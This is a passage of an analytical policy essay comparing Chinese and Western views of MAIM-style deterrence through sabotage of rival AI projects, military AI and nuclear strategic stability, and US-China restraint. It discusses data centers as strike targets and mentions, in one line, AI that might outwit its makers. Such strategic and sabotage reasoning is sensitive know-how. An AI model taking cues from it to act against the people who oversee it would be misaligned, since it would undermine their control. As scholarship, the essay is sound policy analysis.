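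They also argue that Cold War methods would suit AI poorly. Bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium and elaborate facilities, which inspectors can monitor, while AI needs algorithms, data and computing power and spreads more easily. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis helped to produce nuclear controls, and AI had not had a comparable crisis when they wrote. They see Cold War thinking in the January 2025 US export framework, which barred China, Russia, North Korea and others from advanced chips, model weights and cloud services. They expect such a blockade to speed up work on substitutes, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. They concede that DeepSeek's success may not mean China has broken through the American controls.

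Su and Jia think that many analysts compare AI with nuclear weapons out of habit. Security scholars had already applied nuclear ideas to cyberweapons and drones, and several prominent writers on AI had spent years studying nuclear weapons. But Su and Jia also accuse American hawks of choosing the Cold War comparison on purpose, to mobilize opinion at home for a hard line against China. Their criticism is milder than that of the September 2026 editorials, which treated American alarm as entirely a scheme.

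### Why the comparison could make sabotage more likely

Su and Jia say that the comparison quickly turns AI into a security issue. Scholars use the term securitization for treating an issue as a matter of national survival, which justifies exceptional measures. Burning down a data center in a country with which one is at peace would be such a measure. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for much the same shift in attitudes that Su and Jia fear. They write that as security experts grasp the danger, norms should become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it in the name of self-preservation". They expect that governments will then have little difficulty justifying sabotage to audiences at home and abroad.

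The disagreement is partly about whether the danger is real. If superintelligence would allow one state to disarm another, a government is right to call it a matter of national survival. Su and Jia advise against letting superintelligence dominate the discussion, but they never argue that it is impossible. Their advice is sensible for most purposes but gives a defense ministry little guidance.

They also claim that the more a technology affects national security, the more its development shifts to a few participants working in secret. Their evidence is the development of nuclear weapons, which is an odd choice for an article against nuclear analogies, though they could answer that the claim is about how frightened governments behave, whatever the technology. Their contemporary example is the debate over whether OpenAI and DeepSeek should publish their models, in which opponents of publication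 say that it helps adversaries. MAIM models its deterrence on nuclear weapons but depends on each government being able to see its rival's projects, so any secrecy that the nuclear comparison encouraged would weaken that deterrence.

Third, Su and Jia argue that talk of nuclear-style controls gives states a reason to rush AI development, which wastes resources and feeds an arms race. Such talk reminds governments of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognized as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967 and asked all others not to acquire nuclear weapons. A state expecting similar rules for AI would want to get ahead before they took effect. Su and Jia were writing about regulation, but the same reasoning applied to MAIM would suggest that a state should cross the red line before its rivals have agreed where it is and built the means to enforce it. This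 incentive is plausible, but they give no example of a government speeding up its AI program for fear of a future treaty.

### Their remedy

Su and Jia ask scholars to return to the technology itself and strip away the political meanings that the nuclear comparison has added. They note that nobody fully understands how neural networks learn, that engineers adjust them largely by experience, and that their uses are hard to foresee. They conclude that people must learn to live with this uncertainty. They add that AI also has stabilizing effects, since it is an "infrastructure technology" and not only a "weapon technology".

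Su and Jia argue that scholars should correct the public's fears. They cite research finding that public worry about AI came from what experts said, since there had been no actual disaster. An anxious public makes it harder for leaders to compromise and may push them toward a more aggressive foreign policy. Su and Jia suggest calmer comparisons, including the internet, electricity, food safety rules, and even aspartame and polyethylene, which, like AI, are mostly ingredients in other products. They also say policymakers should decide openly and involve more kinds of participants.

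This program has two weaknesses. Su and Jia hold that risk is political, constructed through stories and struggled over, but they expect a return to technical facts to settle the argument. They also insist that nobody knows what AI's dangers are, yet if that ignorance is really common, they cannot know that present fears are exaggerated, as they claim. A military planner could accept that the ignorance is common and still conclude that his country needs insurance, including the ability to disable a rival's project.

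### Which objections reach MAIM

The missing bottom line is a serious problem for MAIM. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for deterrence, including that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, that others can monitor the line, and that the state making the threat can communicate it clearly. A ban on nuclear tests would satisfy these conditions reasonably well. If AI risk is a matter of common ignorance, rivals may not know which step is dangerous, in which case the first condition fails regardless of monitoring.

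Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they defend some vagueness by noting that in law the word "reasonable" guides behavior without a precise definition. However, courts can later decide what "reasonable" meant, and no court would settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing. Su and Jia's objection has weakened somewhat since 2025, because the Chinese safety framework of September 2026 also warned of recursive self-improvement, which is where Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line. Sharing this concern is still far from agreeing on a threshold, and further from agreeing on what may happen to a state that crosses it.

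The dispersal of AI risk limits what MAIM could achieve. Sabotage works against a danger in one place, such as a training run in a particular building, but not against a model that thousands of people have already downloaded or the many small harms that AI can do in ordinary use. Hendrycks and colleagues never meant MAIM to handle those dangers, however. They rely on nonproliferation to deal with terrorists and rogue states, and Su and Jia attack this part of their strategy most directly. The two sides are still closer than they look, because Su and Jia say that regulators should control the components through which AI spreads rather than its finished forms. Chips and model weights are such components, but Su and Jia reject export controls and do not say which controls they would accept.

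The argument from openness does not refute MAIM, because although a model is easy to copy, a company that wants to train one at the frontier still needs an enormous amount of hardware in a few large, hot and conspicuous buildings. Su and Jia come close to admitting this when they say that computing power was not a bottleneck until large language models made it one, which they give as an example of how unpredictably AI's requirements change. Their solar panel comparison does not suit a frontier data center, which has more in common with a power station. But their bottleneck example also points to a risk for MAIM. If researchers found a method that needed far less computing power, the targets could shrink or scatter, and the deterrent would be lost.

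The war in the Gulf has since shown that armies can find and hit data centers. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* (2026) reports that Iran struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. A strike on March 11 then hit a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard. Damage to the Amazon sites was moderate, but it disrupted banking and consumer services. The attacks are good evidence that data centers are vulnerable. But because they hit commercial sites rather than places where companies train frontier models, and came during a war, they are weak evidence that anyone could stop a great power's AI project by attacking its data centers in peacetime.

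Most of the "Cold War" error is also irrelevant to MAIM. A government can fear a rival's decisive advantage without a bipolar world or a closed economy, and Hendrycks and Khoja use Russia as an example as readily as China. Economic interdependence might make sabotage more harmful to the saboteur's own economy. More great powers would mean more possible saboteurs, which could strengthen the threat but also make mistakes more likely.

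### The RAND critique

Such objections are not unique to China. Su and Jia rely heavily on Western scholars, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. But the American critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr addressed MAIM directly in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (March 13, 2025). They instead judged the proposal largely by the standards of nuclear strategy and found that it failed them.

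Apart from the objection that a racer has little to lose, their strongest points concern knowledge and timing. As Mazarr later summarized them, intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to act. A state that raced fast enough to reach superintelligence before its rivals struck could also prevent them from striking, which would nullify their threats. With each government watching the other almost to the point of paranoia, the three feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

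Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency correctly flags 9 of them but also flags 20 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 27 projects, 18 of them harmless, so a government that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong two times out of three. The common ignorance that Su and Jia describe makes the problem worse. An agency watching for nuclear weapons can estimate its error rates from past programs. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so an agency watching for one would not know whether its false-alarm rate was 20 percent or 80 percent.

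Rehman develops the point about detection in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. In the days and weeks after the Soviet Union secretly tested its first nuclear device, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still did not believe the test had happened until they saw further evidence. Rehman doubts that superintelligence will have any equivalent of those filters, and expects recognition to come slowly and in stages. Like Su and Jia, he cites Ding on the slow spread of general technologies, and stresses open-source development and the leading role of private companies. He also notes a difference missing from their table: nuclear security is about controlling people, while AI safety is also about controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

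Rehman nevertheless thinks the nuclear comparison has "a partial utility", because no other body of strategic thought is as rich on mutual vulnerability and escalation. His two co-authors on the RAND commentary have since drawn a lesson about resilience from the Cold War, Mazarr in "Resilient Equilibrium" and Mueller in work with Frelinger. Su and Jia would probably object to Mazarr's strategy too, since it involves concealing AI infrastructure, the kind of secrecy they expect when people think of AI as a strategic weapon.

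### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics have taken the nuclear comparison too seriously. They say the parallel with MAD was "pedagogical" and the argument rests on AI's own features. They see little use in criticisms that test MAIM against MAD's assumptions, such as rational leaders, overwhelming arsenals and a secure ability to strike back, because these were often shaky in the nuclear case too and MAD succeeded anyway. They also read Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* as judging MAIM by standards that suit only a threat of retaliation. Finally, they set MAIM a more modest goal than MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades. MAIM has to hold for some years, until governments can move to a system they can verify.

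This answers much of Su and Jia's case. If MAIM depends only on a motive for sabotage and on vulnerable buildings, it does not matter whether AI spreads like solar power or plutonium. But the best reason to think that mutual threats can keep the peace is that they seem to have done so between nuclear powers. If MAIM works by a different mechanism, that record does not support it, and its defenders must show separately that threats to strike first can be stable.

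Their preferred parallel, the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program, is also a nuclear comparison. Su and Jia's objections apply to it even more strongly, since inspectors and spies in Iran were looking for known materials in known kinds of facilities. A Chinese reader would also have reason to wonder whether the comparison puts China in Iran's position.

### Chinese scholars who borrow from the nuclear age

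Not all Chinese scholars agree with Su and Jia. Su and Jia cite a 2023 Chinese article, *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("The international security challenges of AI and their governance"), by Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and colleagues, for the view that Washington and Beijing could learn from Soviet-American cooperation against proliferation. Zhu and Chen are at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In the abstract, Zhu and colleagues list the lessons of arms control as only one of several proposals, alongside a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and rules for how the technology develops, and predict that no single proposal will prevail in the short term. Elsewhere Su and Jia approvingly quote Chen and Zhu's remark that uncertainty is normal in international security and certainty is scarce.

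In the same issue as Su and Jia's article, Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University suggests a way around the disagreement in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"). He sorts AI relations between countries by how high the risk is and how easily people can identify it, which gives four types: regulated control, joint development, competitive confrontation and cautious isolation. His cases include military modernization, the control of nuclear risks, green industry and the race in large language models. This usefully corrects Su and Jia, who write as though common ignorance covered all of AI. Some AI risks are technical and fairly easy to identify, and arms control methods may work well enough for those. Qi Haotian also warns that governments that rate the same risk differently will differ in their willingness to cooperate, which makes friction more likely. MAIM would be especially vulnerable to such differences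 because it requires both governments to regard the same project as intolerable.

Other Chinese scholars readily use concepts from nuclear strategy when they write about weapons. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on China-US strategic stability"), Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) assess American military AI by its effects on crisis stability and arms-race stability, the two standards that MAIM's proponents and critics also use.

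## The argument that American military AI encourages first strikes and arms racing

Ding, of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang, of Fudan University, examine how the American military's adoption of AI affects the nuclear balance between China and the United States. They conclude that the Pentagon's use of AI in weapons, intelligence and nuclear command makes both a nuclear first strike and an arms race more likely. Their article came out in issue 2 of 2025 of 国际展望, a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, so they almost certainly wrote it before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. It responds to a related American policy and does not discuss superintelligence or the sabotage of data centers.

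Ding and Jiang find the broader Chinese use of "strategic stability" too loose and keep the Cold War meaning, which makes their argument easier to compare with American work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) addresses many of the same questions. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, finds good arguments on both sides and no evidence that could settle the matter, because armed forces have hardly begun to put modern AI into their nuclear systems.

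### The incentive to strike first

Ding and Jiang point out that China's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on its second-strike capability, the weapons that would survive an attack. They fear AI will help American forces find these weapons. They say American stealth drones secretly drop sensors, and software combines the readings into a constantly updated picture of where mobile missile launchers are and how they patrol. Researchers at the University of Missouri have also trained a system to pick out suspected Chinese air-defense sites in satellite images.

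They argue that AI also makes American bombers and missiles better at getting through Chinese defenses, and helps American defenses stop whatever China fires back. They cite the US Missile Defense Agency's work on machine learning and a system called Pathfinder, which searches data from North American warning radars for small aircraft that operators might miss. They conclude that nuclear war becomes more likely when attack grows stronger relative to defense in this way.

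Suppose, with invented figures, that China has 100 launchers with one missile each. If an American attack destroyed 80 launchers and American defenses stopped 30 percent of the remaining missiles, 14 would get through. If AI raised those figures to 90 launchers and 50 percent, 5 would get through. Neither improvement is dramatic, but together they would cut China's retaliation by almost two-thirds.

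Horowitz doubts that AI will bring improvements like these soon. An attacker must track every mobile launcher at once across a large country, pass the locations to its forces, and hit the launchers before they move, while the defender tries to hide them. Submarines are harder still to track. Underwater drones small enough to escape notice have little power, and signals travel badly in seawater. Even Chinese submarines, which must pass through known straits to reach the open ocean, would take a great many sensors to follow. He thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

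He does accept that fear alone could do damage, because a government that loses confidence in its second-strike capability might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, before it loses its weapons. Ding and Jiang attribute the temptation to strike first to Washington and do not ask whether Beijing might feel it too, presumably because Chinese policy rules out a first strike.

Some Chinese scholars reject the premise that military AI undermines strategic stability. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (roughly, "The effect of AI on the form of war and its strategic significance"), argued that AI strengthens the conventional forces of great powers without affecting the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence. They expected cheap unmanned units in decentralized networks to fight and survive better, which would help preserve a fragile balance. They were writing before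 large language models, and about AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules.

### Escalation on a machine's advice

Ding and Jiang also worry about decisions made during a crisis. The United States promises to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must confirm any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Ding and Jiang expect this person to follow the machine anyway. War is getting faster, and they cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that, with American military support, cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A commander under such pressure will want a system to process the information. They also argue that people tend to trust machines too much, and give the example of Lavender, an Israeli system for choosing targets in Gaza, whose operators said they did little more than approve its suggestions.

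They give four reasons why the advice could be bad:

- Developers have very little data about nuclear crises on which to train a system.
- Some military sites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a system may misread an attack on one of them.
- An enemy can feed the system false signals.
- American developers may build their hostility toward China into it, which would make it more likely to recommend an attack.

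Their claims about trust have experimental support. Horowitz cites research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who had people monitor a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also recalls that in 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted the machine more might have passed the warning on.

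Horowitz thinks such overconfidence may be temporary. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents and disappointments, and finally about as much as it deserves. The danger that Ding and Jiang describe would arise mainly in the early period. Armed forces also have reasons to be careful, since they want weapons that work and leaders want to control them. Faster detection could even give a leader more time to think before a missile lands.

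Ding and Jiang's evidence is also weaker than their conclusion that AI is steadily penetrating American nuclear forces. They mention an upgrade to the system that carries nuclear orders, but they describe better data storage and memory. Their example of improved warheads concerns parts that help a bomb explode at the right moment. They say an uncrewed version of the B-21 bomber might one day carry out nuclear strikes, but Horowitz reports that the United States decided not to pursue that option. Horowitz also quotes the general then in charge of American bombers, who said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

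### The arms race

Ding and Jiang describe three ways in which American military AI feeds an arms race. The most direct is that China responds. They write that Beijing is forced to make up for its weaknesses when it judges that its existing forces cannot meet a new threat. China has developed the DF-41, a mobile missile that can carry several warheads, and has worked to make its nuclear forces harder to find. It has also invested in drones, electronic warfare, lasers and submarine detection to weaken American surveillance, command systems and nuclear strike forces. In the invented example above, China would need 280 launchers instead of 100 to get 14 missiles through again. An American planner might not see nearly three times as many launchers as purely defensive.

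American military AI also makes weapons harder to control. Governments once kept the most important military technologies in their own laboratories, but private companies lead in AI. Arms control agreements are easier to reach with few participants, and AI development involves many. Companies also want to sell their products widely, which lowers the price and spreads the technology.

The third problem is that neither side can tell what the other has. Ding and Jiang draw on Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, who holds that governments build weapons in response to the threat they perceive, which may be greater than the real one. A government can calm its rival by making its intentions clear or by letting the rival inspect its weapons. Ding and Jiang think neither method works for military AI. Intentions are hard to make clear because nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches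 a decision, and because the same drone can scout or attack. Inspection is difficult because military AI consists largely of software, which can be hidden in ordinary computing infrastructure and may have changed by the time the inspectors return. Ding and Jiang also say that "robust" systems may conceal their abilities, which looks like a mistake. They define robustness as a system's ability to keep working properly under pressure, which has nothing to do with concealment.

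Much of this argument applies to Chinese military AI too, and some Chinese officers have written as though it does. In *管控好智能化风险* ("Managing the risks of intelligentization"), published in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020) describe a prisoner's dilemma. Each great power would be safer if all waited until AI was reliable, but none dares to fall behind, so all take the risk. They imagine a fully automated battlefield on which AI systems quickly identify targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers. The other side would have so little time to react that the urge to strike first would grow sharply. They blame "some countries" and the technology itself, without naming the United States.

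Ding and Jiang also use the language of the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other, but they assume that Washington adopts AI to keep its military superiority and hegemony while Beijing only reacts. On that assumption, every new American system justifies another Chinese one, and restraint has to begin in Washington. A Pentagon official could make the same argument with the countries reversed, starting from China's DF-41 missile.

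### Build and negotiate

They first advise Beijing to arm itself. They think control of machine intelligence could decide wars as control of the land and the sea once did, and they want China to develop its theory of "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI is built into weapons, planning and command. They want China to improve its chips, networks, data storage and algorithms, and to use AI to coordinate unmanned forces. They hope this will let China overtake a stronger rival "on the bend", as a Chinese phrase puts it. They also want better early-warning and command systems, which would give leaders more time and reduce the danger of a hasty mistake.

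The last recommendation fits badly with the rest of the article. Ding and Jiang expect American commanders who use AI to interpret warnings to trust it blindly and escalate, but they expect Chinese commanders who do the same to make better judgments. They also list submarine detection among China's achievements, but if American tracking of Chinese submarines is dangerous because it weakens China's ability to retaliate, Chinese tracking of American submarines should be dangerous too.

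Horowitz's main conclusion is that the governments most likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces are those least sure that they could retaliate. According to Ding and Jiang, American AI is making China less sure that it could. The danger they attribute to American systems may therefore appear first in China, as Beijing turns to faster and more automated warning to protect a force it considers vulnerable. Horowitz adds that authoritarian governments may find automation attractive because they distrust their own soldiers. He presents both claims as theoretical expectations, however, and China has said it will not give AI a key role in nuclear decisions.

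Ding and Jiang also advise China to promote international rules. China should propose that humans supervise every use of AI in nuclear weapons, that crews of AI systems train for accidents, and that governments avoid immature technology with grave consequences. It could also ask nuclear powers to stop planning to launch on warning, meaning before an incoming missile has landed. They want companies involved in setting the rules because companies build most of the technology. Their motive is partly competitive, since they expect a leading role for China in rule-setting bodies to restrain Washington's search for absolute military superiority.

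They propose several joint steps with the United States:

- a shared commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Xi and President Biden had already endorsed in November 2024
- strict testing of weapons that use AI
- better crisis hotlines, and advance notice of sensitive operations
- an agreement not to use immature technology, and not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear systems
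- talks between unofficial experts, or between experts and officials, leading to regular high-level meetings

Horowitz recommends some similar measures. He wants an agreement on "autonomous incidents", under which governments would share information about autonomous military systems. It would be modeled on the agreement that the American and Soviet navies made in 1972 to prevent collisions and misunderstandings at sea. He and the two Chinese scholars agree more about remedies than about causes. The recommendations they share suggest that a Chinese expert can consider American military AI a threat and still want to negotiate about it, as long as China arms in the meantime.

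### Computing centers as targets

MAIM requires each side to be able to disable the other's projects, and at least one published PLA text treats a rival's computing centers as targets. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that in May 2025 PLA Daily described "counter-AI warfare" against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power, and recommended attacking all three at once. The attacks on computing power include physical and cyber strikes on data centers and their communication links, and attempts to overload the enemy's computers with noise.

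The idea fits an established way of thinking in the PLA. Engstrom's 2018 RAND study, *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, describes how the PLA seeks to win by breaking the links and key points that hold an enemy's forces together, instead of destroying those forces one by one. Data centers that process intelligence for an army are an obvious key point. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Emphases in the PLA's Operational Centers of Gravity* reports that PLA Daily has also put more emphasis on information as a factor in choosing a campaign's decisive points, and interprets this as preparation for operations against Taiwan.

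These texts concern war, and mostly the battlefield. The military exercises Defense One describes involve decoys and false signals, such as one at Zhurihe in which dummy guns lured an opposing force into revealing its positions. None rehearses an attack on a data center. The published texts do not propose disabling an American company's training run in peacetime or say when China would do so. A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it, so PLA writing on counter-AI warfare describes a means of carrying out MAIM but does not give the warning that deterrence requires.

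Xu and Yang come closer to discussing peacetime when they write that intruding into and damaging a potential enemy's systems is normal, because war is a competition. They offer this as a reason military AI may be unreliable, not as a plan. Still, five years before the MAIM paper, two military authors writing in the PLA's own newspaper assumed that rivals would tamper with each other's AI.

The Gulf war has since made data centers less remarkable as wartime targets. Both sides struck commercial sites, according to DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026), so a Chinese officer who now listed data centers as targets would be describing recent practice.

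### What the argument implies for sabotage

Ding and Jiang's reasoning can be extended to a standing American threat against Chinese AI projects, although they have not done this and might object to it. By their logic, the most likely result is more armament. If China must answer American surveillance with better missiles and drones, it would hardly ignore a threat to its data centers. Beijing could protect the sites, build the means to attack American ones, or do both. Doing both would create the mutual threat that MAIM describes, but through an arms race and without the agreed limits that Hendrycks and Khoja want.

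Whether a threat of sabotage would encourage a nuclear first strike is less clear. A country that loses a data center still has its missiles and can retaliate, so the calculation about launchers does not apply. That changes if the same computers also support nuclear warning or command. Ding and Jiang warn that AI may mistake an attack on a site with both nuclear and conventional uses for an attack on nuclear forces. People could make the same mistake about a computing center. If Chinese officers found American intruders in a network that served both a company and the missile forces, they might conclude that Washington was preparing a nuclear strike when it only wanted to slow a training run.

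Their argument also gives Beijing a stronger motive to stop an American superintelligence project. They fear AI that gets a little better each year at finding launchers and submarines, while Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could find all of them. Anyone who believes that modest tools already endanger China's deterrent should be much more alarmed by superintelligence, and might see sabotage as a way to protect it. Horowitz's reassurances do not cover superintelligence, because he deliberately leaves out general-purpose systems that could invent new methods.

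The proposal to leave nuclear AI systems alone could become a first limit on sabotage, but only if each government knew which computing centers it covered. If software can be hidden in ordinary infrastructure, as Ding and Jiang say, an American agency would have to rely on China to identify those centers, and Beijing would have an incentive to include its most valuable sites. Inspections might settle such disputes, but Horowitz expects Washington to be especially wary of any agreement that reveals what its systems can do, and Chinese officials would probably be as reluctant to have their own systems inspected.

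## Mutual vulnerability and negotiated restraint

Ding and Jiang's proposal that China and the United States not interfere with the AI in each other's nuclear systems draws on an older Chinese argument about how unequal powers can coexist. Chinese nuclear experts have long held that both countries would be safer if the United States accepted its vulnerability to Chinese nuclear weapons. That reasoning is the best Chinese case that mutual restraint in AI could be stabilizing, and it also explains why Beijing would find MAIM's version of restraint hard to accept. The Chinese texts below deal with nuclear weapons, military AI or relations between the two governments, and none mentions MAIM, so applying them to sabotage requires inference.

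### Two meanings of strategic stability

Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese arms control specialist, divides Chinese writers on strategic stability into two schools. Men Honghua of Tongji University represents a holistic school, which uses the term to mean the overall stability of relations between countries. In this view, nuclear weapons are one factor among many, and talks about them should cover other subjects too. The holistic school has wide influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. The essay's author and the military scholar Lu Yin belong to a narrower school, which, like Ding and Jiang, keeps the original American meaning of low incentives to strike first or engage in an arms race. This school has less academic influence, but its members often take part in nuclear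 dialogues.

China's leaders currently use "strategic stability" in the holistic sense, which is not specific to weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to build what Beijing calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xi explained at the White House in September that this meant mostly cooperation, competition within limits, differences under control and a prospect of peace, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"). Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, repeated the phrase in November and added that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026).

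A threat of sabotage fails the holistic standard almost by definition. A government that keeps cyberweapons ready to use against the other country's most valuable companies is not keeping differences under control, however well the threat deters. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. MAIM forbids a bid for monopoly but does not limit the rest of the rivalry, including the chip controls. A negotiator who takes the holistic view would ask why China should bind itself on superintelligence while Washington continued to restrict its supply of chips.

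Under the holistic standard, almost any American policy Beijing dislikes can count as destabilizing, which makes it hard to tell dangerous steps from irritating ones. The standard also encourages both governments to trade unrelated issues against each other. At their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi raised Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants, telephone fraud and AI in the same remarks, according to Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). An agreement on AI could stall over a dispute about arms sales to Taiwan.

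Under the narrow standard, sabotage would undermine stability only if it made a nuclear attack more likely or fed an arms race, and a cyber operation that quietly spoiled a training run might do neither. If that run would have given one country the means to find all the other's missile launchers, stopping it might even reduce the danger of a first strike. The narrow school should therefore be more open to MAIM's reasoning, though its members have not taken it up. They would still want attacks kept away from nuclear command systems, and the Brookings essay describes restraint in cyberspace as a shared interest because of the danger of an accidental launch.

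### Exposed cities and hidden missiles

China has had a no-first-use policy since the day of its first nuclear test in 1964. According to the Brookings essay, Chinese leaders decided to build the bomb in the 1950s largely because of the American nuclear threat, and they hoped for a limited ability to strike back. Such a force can deter an attacker without matching its arsenal, as long as the attacker can't be sure of escaping retaliation.

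China has lived with its vulnerability to a much larger American arsenal and wants the United States to accept some vulnerability in return. The essay calls this "asymmetric strategic stability". The arsenals would remain unequal, but the stronger side would accept the weaker side's ability to retaliate and stop trying to remove it.

Mutual vulnerability depends on concealment. After acquiring long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, China kept so few that they might not have survived an attack. It therefore relied on "quantitative ambiguity", refusing to disclose how many it had. As a hypothetical example, if American planners could destroy 20 Chinese missiles and thought China was equally likely to have 20 or 25, an attack would carry an even chance of leaving China five missiles to retaliate with, and few presidents would take that risk. When American detection improved, ambiguity was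 no longer enough, and China developed submarine-launched missiles and mobile launchers on land.

Chinese strategists therefore see no contradiction in accepting vulnerability while hiding their weapons, because hiding them protects the means of retaliation and leaves the population vulnerable. They are alarmed by American "damage limitation", the effort to destroy or intercept enough Chinese weapons to make retaliation bearable. Ding and Jiang's fears about the tracking of launchers and submarines are part of this older complaint, but missile defense worries Chinese experts most. Guo Xiaobing, of China's Institute of Contemporary International Relations, noted that Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defense system, is the first that Washington has openly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. According to the essay, Chinese experts see this as a public abandonment of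 strategic stability.

The essay is less persuasive about American fears. It reports that some Americans refuse to accept vulnerability because they think a China secure from nuclear attack would be bolder with its conventional forces, but it treats this as another excuse for opposing mutual vulnerability and does not answer it. It also says that China's nuclear growth supports stability, without saying how much growth would be enough. It concedes that experts in both countries are more sensitive to changes in the other side's forces than in their own.

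### From missile defense to superintelligence

The objection to missile defense is the part of this reasoning that applies best to superintelligence. Chinese experts object to Golden Dome because it might let the United States attack without fearing retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence could have the same effect, and they list a working missile defense among the things it might produce. Chinese experts who want Washington to give up damage limitation therefore have the same reason to want it to stop seeking a strategic monopoly, and they could propose Chinese restraint in exchange.

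The strongest case for restraint that Chinese premises support is that each government would give up the one capability that could free it from fear of the other. The two would not need equal numbers of data centers, just as asymmetric stability does not require equal arsenals. This would suit China, which American export controls have cut off from the best chips. The ABM Treaty, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, was a similar bargain.

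The way MAIM would enforce the bargain is harder to fit into Chinese nuclear thinking. Nuclear deterrence leaves cities exposed and protects weapons, while MAIM requires AI projects to stay exposed. To a Chinese strategist, a data center that might produce a decisive weapon could look more like a missile launcher than a city, and China has spent decades making its launchers harder to find. A defender of MAIM might reply that superintelligence is more like missile defense than a missile, so leaving it exposed is stabilizing. Missile defense is the better comparison for a project that aims at dominance, and a deterrent missile is closer to one that only keeps a country from falling behind, but outsiders might not be able to tell the two projects apart.

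Ambiguity about AI projects also has different effects from ambiguity about missiles, which can deter without ever being used. Suppose that Washington knew of 20 Chinese AI sites and thought there was an even chance of five more hidden ones. If it disabled the 20, there would still be an even chance that the work was continuing. That doubt might discourage Washington from attacking, as it does with missiles. But it would also make racing more attractive to China, because sabotage would be less likely to stop it and a hidden project could win the race. The same doubt would give Washington a reason to race as well.

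MAIM also fits poorly with China's nuclear policy. That policy promises retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens action against a rival that has not attacked anyone. The no-first-use pledge covers only nuclear weapons, so a cyberattack on a data center would not break it. But China's nuclear diplomacy rests on the claim that it only retaliates, so announcing that it might disable foreign companies' projects in peacetime would hurt it politically. It could prepare to do so in secret, but that would not deter rivals who did not know about the threat.

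Chinese nuclear reasoning therefore supports a mutual promise not to seek dominance much better than it supports enforcing that promise by sabotage. But such a promise means little if neither side can verify it, and the Brookings essay shows why Chinese experts are wary of opening sensitive sites. In the early 1990s China received American nuclear scientists at its weapons laboratory and its test site. The United States had indicated that it would receive Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site, but then refused. The two countries' weapons laboratories began a joint program in the mid-1990s, which ended after the congressional Cox Report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In 2001 the Bush administration asked the organizers of an unofficial conference series to take strategic stability off the agenda.

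This is one side's account, and the risk of espionage, which the Americans suspected, also makes inspections difficult. An inspector who sees enough of a data center to confirm that nobody is running an intelligence recursion there may also see enough to copy something valuable. American companies would fear this as much as Chinese companies would.

### What Chinese participants propose instead of threats

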